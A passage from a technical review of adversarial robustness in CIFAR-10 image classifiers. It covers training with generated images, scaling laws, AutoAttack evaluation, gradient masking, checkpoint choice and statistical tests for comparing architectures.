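The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contains offensive pictures. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, found a substitute that needs no outside pictures. Their procedure has four steps:

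1. Train a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best one they tried was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture.
2. Sample a large number of new pictures and store them.
3. Label each picture with an ordinary classifier. Theirs was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test images.
4. Fill each training batch with a fixed share α of original images and a share 1 − α of generated ones, and attack both kinds.

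With ℓ for the loss after the attack and g for the labelling classifier, the network minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\ell(x,g(x))\big]$$

With α = 0.3, a million DDPM images raised WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%. The choice of generator made a large difference. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of image quality that compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better.

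| Source of one million images | FID | Robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73 |

Even blurry random images helped a little. FID does not fully predict the benefit, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the DDPM but gives 2.56 points less robustness. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour of each generated image and found that, for the DDPM, these neighbours were split more evenly among training images, test images and other generated images. They acknowledge that their distance measure was crude, but it agreed better with the robustness results than FID did.

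In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. They specified a class for each generated image and used it as the label. Training WRN-28-10 with a million of these images gave a robust accuracy of 63.35%. When they generated images without specifying a class and labelled them with a classifier, robust accuracy was 62.45%. Cutting the sampling steps from 20 to 5 produced much worse images, with an FID of 35.54, and lowered robust accuracy to 57.78%.

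For their set of one million generated images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that a classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated. Comparing their results for one million and five million images therefore varies how the images were selected as well as how many there were.

### Whether larger networks gain more from extra data

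The next table shows robust accuracy for three network sizes. The WRN results with no extra images, 500,000 real images or a million DDPM images come from Rebuffi and colleagues. The ResNet-18 results and those with 100 million DDPM images come from Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, and the EDM results come from Wang and colleagues.

| Extra images | ResNet-18 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) | Lead of WRN-70-16 over WRN-28-10 |
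|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.64 | 54.44 | 57.17 | +2.73 |
| 500,000 from 80 Million Tiny Images | – | 63.05 | 65.88 | +2.83 |
| 1 million from DDPM | – | 60.73 | 63.58 | +2.85 |
| 100 million from DDPM | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 | +2.72 |
| 1 million from EDM | – | 63.35 | 65.54 | +2.19 |
| 50 million from EDM | – | 67.17 | 70.69 | +3.52 |

Extra data adds 6 to 14 points to either wide network, while a sevenfold increase in size adds 2 to 4. ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images beats WRN-70-16 trained without generated images. If a paper compares a new architecture trained on generated images with a baseline trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the data can account for the whole difference in robustness.

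The larger network's lead is nearly constant in the first four rows. It grows from 2.19 to 3.52 points with EDM images, but the recipes for 50 million images differ. WRN-70-16 was trained for 2,000 epochs in batches of 1,024, and WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs in batches of 2,048. The extra 400 epochs probably matter little, since they improved WRN-28-10 by only 0.08 points with 20 million images. Larger batches helped WRN-28-10 in a separate test, so some of the growth in the lead may be real.

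The effect is clearer in small networks. ResNet-18 trails WRN-28-10 by 3.80 points without extra images and by 4.88 with 100 million. When Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added five million generated images on ImageNet and trained for 200 epochs, ResNet-50 gained 0.18 points and the deeper ResNet-152 gained 0.86.

Other parts of the recipe change how much size pays:

- **Augmentation.** CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, helped both wide networks when Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With 500,000 extra pictures, it cost WRN-28-10 0.99 points but gained WRN-70-16 0.68. With CutMix, the larger network's lead therefore grew from 2.57 points without extra pictures to 4.50 with them.
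- **Label accuracy.** When Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues labelled the DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% and WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%. The lead was 1.68 points, down from 2.85 with good labels.

In one experiment, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the real data and tested networks on them. The gap between large and small networks shrank as the training images came to match the test distribution. When 99% of the training images were Gaussian noise and 1% came from BigGAN, WRN-70-16 beat ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. A larger network can apparently make better use of a few good images among many poor ones, so the benefit of network size depends on the quality of the data as well as the amount.

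### Why the stopping rule and training length change

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on different numbers of EDM images and evaluated both the final checkpoint and the one that did best on validation images.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint, AutoAttack (%) | Final checkpoint, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
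| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 10 million | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points when training uses no generated images, but not at all when it uses 500,000 or more. With that many, the network can no longer memorise the training set, so early stopping makes almost no difference.

The gain from adding images levels off after the first million, partly because training is too short to use them all. Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch, whatever the size of the full set. At 70% generated images per batch, 400 epochs use 14 million generated images including repeats, so training can't cover a set of 20 or 50 million. Longer training helps when images are plentiful. With 20 million generated images available, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated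 images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

A comparison on 50,000 images measures how robust each network becomes before it starts to overfit. With plentiful data, it measures how much each network can still learn over a long run. The network that does better on one test may not do better on the other. A larger network may also need more epochs or a different learning rate before its advantage appears.

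There is little direct evidence that extra data reverses architecture rankings. Gowal and colleagues found that WRN-46-15 stayed ahead of WRN-28-20 when they added extra images, but its lead fell from 0.96 to 0.66 points. Changes of this size matter mainly for close comparisons, which include most published claims about network shape.

### A scaling law for size, data and image quality

The most systematic study of these trade-offs is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing almost every image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. With their constants it becomes

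$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss with β = 5, which combines clean and robust performance. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The last term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Lower-quality images raise this remaining loss and reduce the benefit of adding more images.

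A second fit converts the loss L to robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. This is accuracy under a 40-step attack, and it tends to be about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The formula has no interaction between N and D, so it predicts that WRN-70-16 will beat WRN-28-10 by about 2.9 points whatever the number of images. This is close to the gaps of 2.7 to 2.9 points in the first four rows of the table above. But Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good-quality images, because small networks underfitted there. In those cases a larger network should lead by more than the formula predicts, which is consistent with the growing gaps for ResNet-18 with DDPM images and WRN-28-10 with EDM images.

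### Matching training compute

To compare networks at equal compute, Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations in one training step. With ten attack steps, a TRADES step costs about as much as 27 forward passes through the network, while an ordinary training step costs about three. Total training compute is close to

$$C \approx 7822\,N D$$

The constant agrees with the earlier figures for WRN-28-10, which give about 142 multiply-and-add operations per parameter for each image. Counting multiplications and additions separately doubles this, and 142 × 2 × 27 is roughly 7,700. The constant holds only for networks whose stages all have the same width factor, so it has to be recalculated for a reshaped network.

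Minimising the loss for a fixed C gives

$$N^* \propto C^{0.49}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.51}$$

so a larger budget should go about equally into a bigger network and more images. Wang and colleagues' best WRN-70-16 had 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. With the rounded constants above and the best generator in the study (FID 1.65), the formula would spend the same compute on about 90 million parameters and 290 million images.

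Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction with WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger WRN-70-16 at the same training compute. A smaller network can be more robust at equal compute, even though the larger one is more robust when both train on the same number of images. WRN-82-8 also had a different shape and trained on images from additional generators, so the 0.9-point difference doesn't come only from the change in size.

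The best settings also changed with the amount of data. After a hyperparameter search, Bartoldson and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. They doubled the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 for more than 10 million images. Anyone repeating a comparison with more data should therefore retune at least the learning rate and batch size.

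A network half the optimal size, trained on more images, needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same predicted loss, and it takes less compute to run afterwards.

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will plateau near 90% with further scaling, even with perfect generated images. The formula's constants imply a limit of about 84% with the best generator they used. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, nearly a billion times the compute of their largest run.

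This is a long extrapolation. A second formula fitted to the same experiments leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 with perfect data, which lowers the limit to about 87%. Both formulas also assume wide residual networks trained with TRADES, so a better architecture or training method could change the limit.

A small human study gives some independent support. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that WRN-94-16 had misclassified. Assuming they would have recognised all the other test images, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from invalid test images, although three participants from the same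 lab can give only a rough estimate of how much.

### What work since 2025 has added

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which replace convolutions with attention between image patches, using Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images. One of them, ViT-B/2, reached 56.85% accuracy under the PGD-40 attack when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.77% when 90% of each batch was generated images. They tested only final checkpoints, so robust overfitting probably lowered the 56.85% figure. The transformer did best with 90% generated images, compared with 80% for wide residual networks, but its accuracy was only 0.25 points lower at 80%.

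Their larger transformer, ViT-L/2, scored 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, so the extra training added 2.8 points. Wu, Song and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous record of 71.07%, but Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 73.71% with WRN-94-16, which reduces the lead to 1.26 points. WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, the same number as 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images.

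A generator can also help in ways that a count of images doesn't show. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal. This raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy by 0.73 points.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the scaling law's plateau near 90%, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable robustness, repeats the plateau and the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs. The survey also reports that generated images raise the guaranteed accuracy of such networks by up to eight points.

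### Repeating a comparison at two data scales

Researchers comparing two architectures with extra data should train both networks on the same stored files. Using the same generator isn't enough, because the sampling steps, labels and selection all affect the result. They should also keep the share of original images per batch the same for both networks, and report the batch size, the number of weight updates and the total number of images seen. The number of epochs alone is ambiguous when the full set has millions of images.

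Researchers should match the number of images seen if their claim is about learning from the same data, and match training compute if their claim is about a fixed compute budget.

Two practical scales for comparing architectures are CIFAR-10 alone with early stopping, and CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images for 400 epochs. The second gives WRN-28-10 most of the benefit it can get from generated images in 400 epochs. Based on Wang and colleagues' timings, 400 epochs on A100 GPUs take about 90 GPU hours for WRN-28-10 and 530 for WRN-70-16. A claim about record-level robustness needs a longer run with tens of millions of images, which takes at least five times as much compute.

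The quantity to report is the change in the lead between the two scales:

$$\big(R_{B,\text{large}} - R_{A,\text{large}}\big) - \big(R_{B,\text{small}} - R_{A,\text{small}}\big)$$

Repeated runs of WRN-28-10 varied by ±0.39 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by ±0.12 with a million EDM images. If these figures are standard deviations and other networks vary as much, the change in the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points when each of the four scores comes from a single run. A change of less than about 1.2 points could then easily be due to chance.

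## Choosing the attack, the checkpoint and the number of runs

Researchers can match two networks in size, training recipe and data and still rank them wrongly because of errors in the evaluation. An attack may miss more weaknesses in one network than in the other, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint may favor one network's learning curve. Many published gaps between architectures are also no larger than the gap between two training runs of the same network.

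### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to two features of the usual PGD attack, its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy shows what can go wrong. Let z_i be the network's raw score for class i (its logit), p_i the matching probability and y the correct label. Then

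$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network gives the correct label a probability p_y close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes. The computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predicted label. One published CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under an attack using cross-entropy, but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

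Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here z_wrong is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Any constant factor cancels out.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

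- **APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the perturbation bound. At set intervals it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and continues from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same step-size rule with a version of DLR that pushes the image towards one particular wrong class. It tries nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
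- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the bound. It also tries nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, looks only at the network's output scores, and keeps the changes that help. It may query the network 5,000 times.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The attacks complement each other because each can fail badly where another succeeds. Across the 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested, the largest gap in robust accuracy between one attack and the best of the four was under 12 points for APGD-DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD-CE. For 13 of the 49 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the published figure.

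### How a weak attack can favour one network

Suppose an attack overestimates the robust accuracy of network A by s_A points and that of network B by s_B. The measured lead of B is then

$$(R_B - R_A) + (s_B - s_A)$$

Even a weak attack ranks two networks correctly if it overestimates their robustness equally, but the overestimates can differ greatly. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's test looked equally robust under APGD-CE, at 57.07% and 57.00%, but scored 43.48% and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

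The training loss is one cause of such differences. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra images, and it scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks. Their WRN-28-10, trained with TRADES and the rest of their final recipe, scored 64.08% under PGD-40 and 62.76% under the stronger suite. Relying on PGD would therefore put the larger network seven points ahead, although it was two points behind under the stronger suite.

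Using the margin loss in the training attack has a similar effect. With extra images, ordinary adversarial training scored 61.53% under a 40-step attack when the training attack used the margin loss, and 61.46% when it used cross-entropy. Under the strong suite, the margin version fell 6.35 points to 55.18%, while the cross-entropy version fell only 3.05 points to 58.41%. These are cases of gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead the attack to perturbations that would fool the network.

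Architecture alone seems to cause smaller errors, at least among convolutional networks trained with the same recipe. Huang, Lu and colleagues used TRADES to train WRN-28-10 and three networks found by automatic architecture search. All four need about five billion FLOPs per image. The table gives each network's average and spread over three runs.

| Network | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop |
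|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 55.90 ± 0.21 | 51.66 ± 0.29 | 4.24 |
| RACL | 55.98 ± 0.15 | 51.37 ± 0.11 | 4.61 |
| AdvRush | 56.99 ± 0.08 | 52.90 ± 0.11 | 4.09 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 52.79 ± 0.08 | 47.48 ± 0.04 | 5.31 |

RACL leads WRN-28-10 by 0.08 points under PGD-20 (standard error about 0.15) and trails it by 0.29 points under AutoAttack (standard error about 0.18). Both gaps are less than two standard errors, so they aren't good evidence that the ranking reverses. RobNet trails WRN-28-10 more clearly, by 3.11 points under PGD-20 and 4.18 under AutoAttack, so PGD-20, the weaker attack, understates RobNet's deficit by about a quarter.

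Larger reversals appear when the training recipes also differ. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested leading ImageNet networks with several attacks. Under 100-step PGD, ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, scored 51.20%, and RWRN-101-2, a wide residual network, scored 51.02%. Under AutoAttack, RWRN-101-2 led by 1.36 points.

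PGD can overestimate robustness even with many steps. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained with a one-step method scored 51.31% under PGD-50 but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps, so the step count is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Researchers also shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests a fixed quarter of the images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust accuracy. Some of the difference could come from an easy sample. Comparing networks within that paper is fair because the test is the same for all of them, but comparing one of its scores with a leaderboard score would favor its network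 by about half a point.

AutoAttack can also be too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Comparing such networks requires a smaller perturbation bound to keep the scores well above zero.

### When the comparison needs an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular network under test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimal test. But designing an attack takes time, and for ordinary networks it would probably change the results little. Xie, Zheng and colleagues ran 17 attacks together on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks. On nine, the networks' scores were only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack.

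The exception, a model that mixes several classifiers, lost another 0.99 points. It had ranked first of the ten under ordinary PGD, at 74.96%, and third under AutoAttack, at 68.06%.

AutoAttack can fail much more badly on networks with unusual parts. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then replaced the combining step with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the original classifier. They also averaged gradients over many random draws and used more steps. This stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. The test used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large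 to be sampling error.

Even standard components can mask gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network, made of ordinary convolutions with a skip connection, in front of a trained classifier. They trained this front end for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the combined network kept 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 60.8% once Square Attack was added. Adversarial images made for the classifier alone reduced the combined network's accuracy to 43.6%. An architecture paper that tested such a front end with AutoAttack could therefore wrongly report a gain of 17 points.

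Several cheap checks can reveal the problem:

- **Compare attacks with and without gradients.** On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov and colleagues' gradient-free version of PGD was the weaker attack, leaving 53% accuracy against 42% for normal PGD. If the gradient-free attack is stronger, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Increase the perturbation bound.** Accuracy should fall to zero well before the attacker may replace the whole image. With the front end, it never did.
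- **Exchange adversarial images.** Images made for one network should rarely fool the other where AutoAttack has failed. This needs no new attack, only one more pass through each network.
- **Test the attack on a case with a known answer.** Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

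An adaptive attack is necessary if either network fails one of these checks, or if it has random behaviour, a preprocessing stage, steps without useful gradients or an unusual way of combining outputs. Randomness can be accidental. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a PyTorch network left in training mode still applies dropout, which switches off random units, and that AutoAttack's warning is easy to miss.

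Attack code can contain mistakes too. The first version of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' report overstated their attack's success because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the bound. They now save the adversarial images and check them with a separate script, which is sensible for any comparison.

### Best, last or selected checkpoint

Because of robust overfitting, a network's robustness at its last checkpoint depends both on how robust it can become and on how much it has overfitted by then. Comparing last checkpoints therefore puts the network that peaks earlier at a disadvantage. Comparing best checkpoints removes most of this effect. Comparing one network's best checkpoint with another's last could create an eight-point gap in robust accuracy between identical networks, judging by the decline that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

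Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images inflates that score, by about 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' experiment, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If a paper chooses both networks' checkpoints this way, most of the inflation cancels, though a network with many nearly equal checkpoints has more chances to score high by luck. If it chooses its own network's checkpoint on the test images and the baseline's on validation images, the whole 0.2 points count in favour of the new network.

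Choosing the checkpoint on validation images avoids this bias but adds noise. With 1,024 images, as Gowal and colleagues used, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. The error in comparing neighbouring checkpoints is smaller, because their results agree on most images, but the chosen checkpoint may still be slightly below the best. This hurts a network more if its robust accuracy has a short, sharp peak during training than if the peak is broad, and weight averaging helps by broadening the peak.

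Selecting checkpoints with a weak attack tends to favor the one that masks its gradients most, so Gowal and colleagues recommend a strong evaluation on the validation images. A practical compromise is to run PGD at every epoch and then APGD-DLR on the few best checkpoints.

Choosing among training runs has the same effect as choosing among checkpoints. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of five is on average 0.27 points above the mean. A paper that reports the best of five runs for its own network and a single run for the baseline would then overstate its network's advantage by 0.27 points on average.

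### How much training runs vary

Two runs with the same settings differ in their initial weights, the order of the images and the random starts of the training attack. Gowal and colleagues' ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a spread of 0.23 points, or 0.25 with extra images. Huang, Lu and colleagues report a similar spread of 0.14 for WRN-70-16 under AutoAttack, and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 for ResNet-18 over five runs, under PGD on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. One-step training can be noisier. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports spreads of 0.45 and 0.58 over three runs for two such methods on WRN-28-10, so the new method's 0.78-point lead over the older one could still be chance.

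These estimates are uncertain. If the runs follow a normal distribution, a spread of 0.23 estimated from ten runs is compatible with a true value from 0.16 to 0.42. The same estimate from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.12 to 1.4.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a much more worrying result for certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the bound changes the label. Ten small networks for handwritten digits, identical except for the random seed, had a spread of 28.9 points in certified robustness but only 0.06 points in ordinary accuracy. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reported confidence intervals.

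The spread of 0.23 doesn't carry over to adversarially trained networks. Le and Cao didn't train their networks to resist attacks, and they tested at bounds where the average certified share fell steeply, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A slight difference between two networks could therefore change the result for most images. Their study is still a good reason to measure the spread in one's own setup.

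### The paired test

A test set is a sample of the images that the network might meet. If a network resists attack on a share p of N images, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or 0.5 points at 50%. If two networks had separate test sets, the error of the difference would be 0.7 points, more than many published gaps. But researchers test both on the same images, and an image that both networks get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of images on which only A is robust and c the number on which only B is. Then

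$$\text{lead of B} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}, \qquad z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The last formula is McNemar's test. If the networks disagree on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their robust accuracy is √1000/10,000, or 0.32 percentage points. Suppose only A is robust on 475 of the 1,000 disputed images and only B on the other 525. B leads by half a point, but z is 1.58, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With this much disagreement, a lead must reach 0.62 points to be significant.

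McNemar's test compares two particular sets of trained weights, but a claim about an architecture has to hold for the weights that training usually produces. One unlucky run could lead to a significant difference between two equally good architectures, so the researcher needs to train each one several times.

However, the two kinds of noise overlap, so adding the two errors as if they were independent would be a mistake. With a spread of 0.23, the difference between two runs of one network varies by 0.23 × √2, or 0.33 points. That is almost exactly the error that 10% disagreement would produce through the choice of test images alone. Runs that differ in score may therefore be about equally good on new images. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan, which found that seeds with better ordinary accuracy on one test set did no better on another.

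With several runs, the researcher can extend the paired test by computing, for each image, the share of B's runs that are robust on it minus the share of A's. The average of these differences is B's lead, and their standard deviation divided by √N is its standard error. This standard error covers the choice of images and most of the run-to-run noise, but not any tendency of a whole run to go well or badly. The researcher should therefore also compute a standard error from the variation between runs, and use the larger of the two.

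### How many runs to train

Let σ be the spread between runs and Δ the smallest gap worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), the number of runs per network is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The table rounds up. The spreads of 0.12 and 0.39 are the ones given earlier for WRN-28-10 with a million generated images and with CIFAR-10 alone, respectively.

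| Spread between runs | Gap of 1.0 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.23 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 3 | 10 | 27 |

The formula assumes that σ is already known, so it gives too few runs when the number is small. If researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs, each network needs about one more. At a spread of 0.23, that means five runs for a gap of 0.5 points and eleven for a gap of 0.3. One run is never enough because it gives no estimate of the spread.

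Researchers often train each network three times. With a spread of 0.23, three runs are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.6 points or more. Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant greatly raises the chance of a false positive.

### Picking the best of many shapes

When researchers rank many architectures and report the winner, noise alone can give it a publishable lead. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with 343 different depth settings and 512 width settings. If all 343 networks were equally robust and runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best single run would be about 0.67 points above the average, and the best of 512 would be about 0.70 above. They reduced this risk by repeating their experiments and by deriving their rule from the pattern among many top-ranked networks.

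The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. When a study compares 342 networks with one baseline, z must reach 3.80 instead of 1.96. Detecting a gap of 0.5 points then takes ten runs per network instead of four, for a total of more than 3,400 runs.

Retraining only the winners takes much less compute. The researcher ranks all the shapes on validation images, trains the best one or two again with new seeds, and reports only the new scores. The old scores can't be included in the average because they were used to choose those shapes. The ranking also should not use the test images. New seeds remove the luck of the training run, but a shape that happens to suit the test images would keep its advantage.

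The same caution applies to a comparison that uses several attacks, datasets and perturbation bounds. The researcher should decide beforehand which result will be the main one and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### A worked protocol for two networks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new network, B, is more robust than WRN-28-10 (A) on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The networks match in FLOPs, and the smallest gap the researcher cares about is half a percentage point.

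1. **Fix the shared settings.** Both networks use TRADES, ten attack steps, a bound of 8/255, ReLU, the stepwise schedule over 200 epochs and weight averaging. The researcher sets aside 1,000 training images for validation.
2. **Search the same grid for each.** Three values of weight decay (2×10⁻⁴, 5×10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³) and three of β (6, 12 and 18) make nine runs per network. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the researcher extends the grid for both.
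3. **Train again with new seeds.** Each network gets five runs with its own best recipe and five with the other network's. With the search, that makes 38 runs. At the hour and a half that Gowal and colleagues needed per run on 32 TPU cores, training takes about 57 hours if B is as fast as A.
4. **Choose checkpoints on the validation images.** The rule is the same for every run, and no run is dropped because of its score. A run that collapses counts as a result, and the researcher reports it.
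5. **Test with the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images.** The researcher saves the adversarial images, checks them with a separate script, records the outcome for each image and looks for signs of gradient masking. If AutoAttack takes too long, Xie, Zheng and colleagues' combination of two attacks needs a quarter of the time and gave slightly lower scores on every network they tried.

The results below are invented to show how to analyse the outcome. With their own recipes, A's five runs score 51.9, 52.3, 52.0, 52.5 and 52.2, and B's score 52.7, 52.9, 52.4, 53.0 and 52.8. The averages for all four combinations are as follows.

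*Invented example 3: robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%)*

| | Recipe chosen for A | Recipe chosen for B |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 52.18 | 51.60 |
| Network B | 52.30 | 52.76 |
| Lead of B | +0.12 | +1.16 |

When each network uses its own recipe, B leads by 0.58 points. The spreads of 0.24 and 0.23 give a standard error of 0.15 and, with the t-distribution for ten runs, a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.92. If the image-by-image calculation gave a larger standard error, say 0.20, the interval to report would be 0.19 to 0.97.

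The researcher could write: "With weight decay and β tuned over the same nine settings, B was 0.58 points more robust than WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.97, five runs each). Its lead was 0.12 points with the recipe chosen for WRN-28-10 and 1.16 with the recipe chosen for B." A paper that reported only the 1.16-point lead could truthfully say that both networks used the same recipe, but the lead would be twice as large as when both were tuned. An interval from −0.2 to 0.6 would mean that the experiment found no clear difference and that any lead for B is probably below 0.6 points, but it would not show that the two networks are equally robust.

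## Which depth-versus-width claims survive a matched comparison

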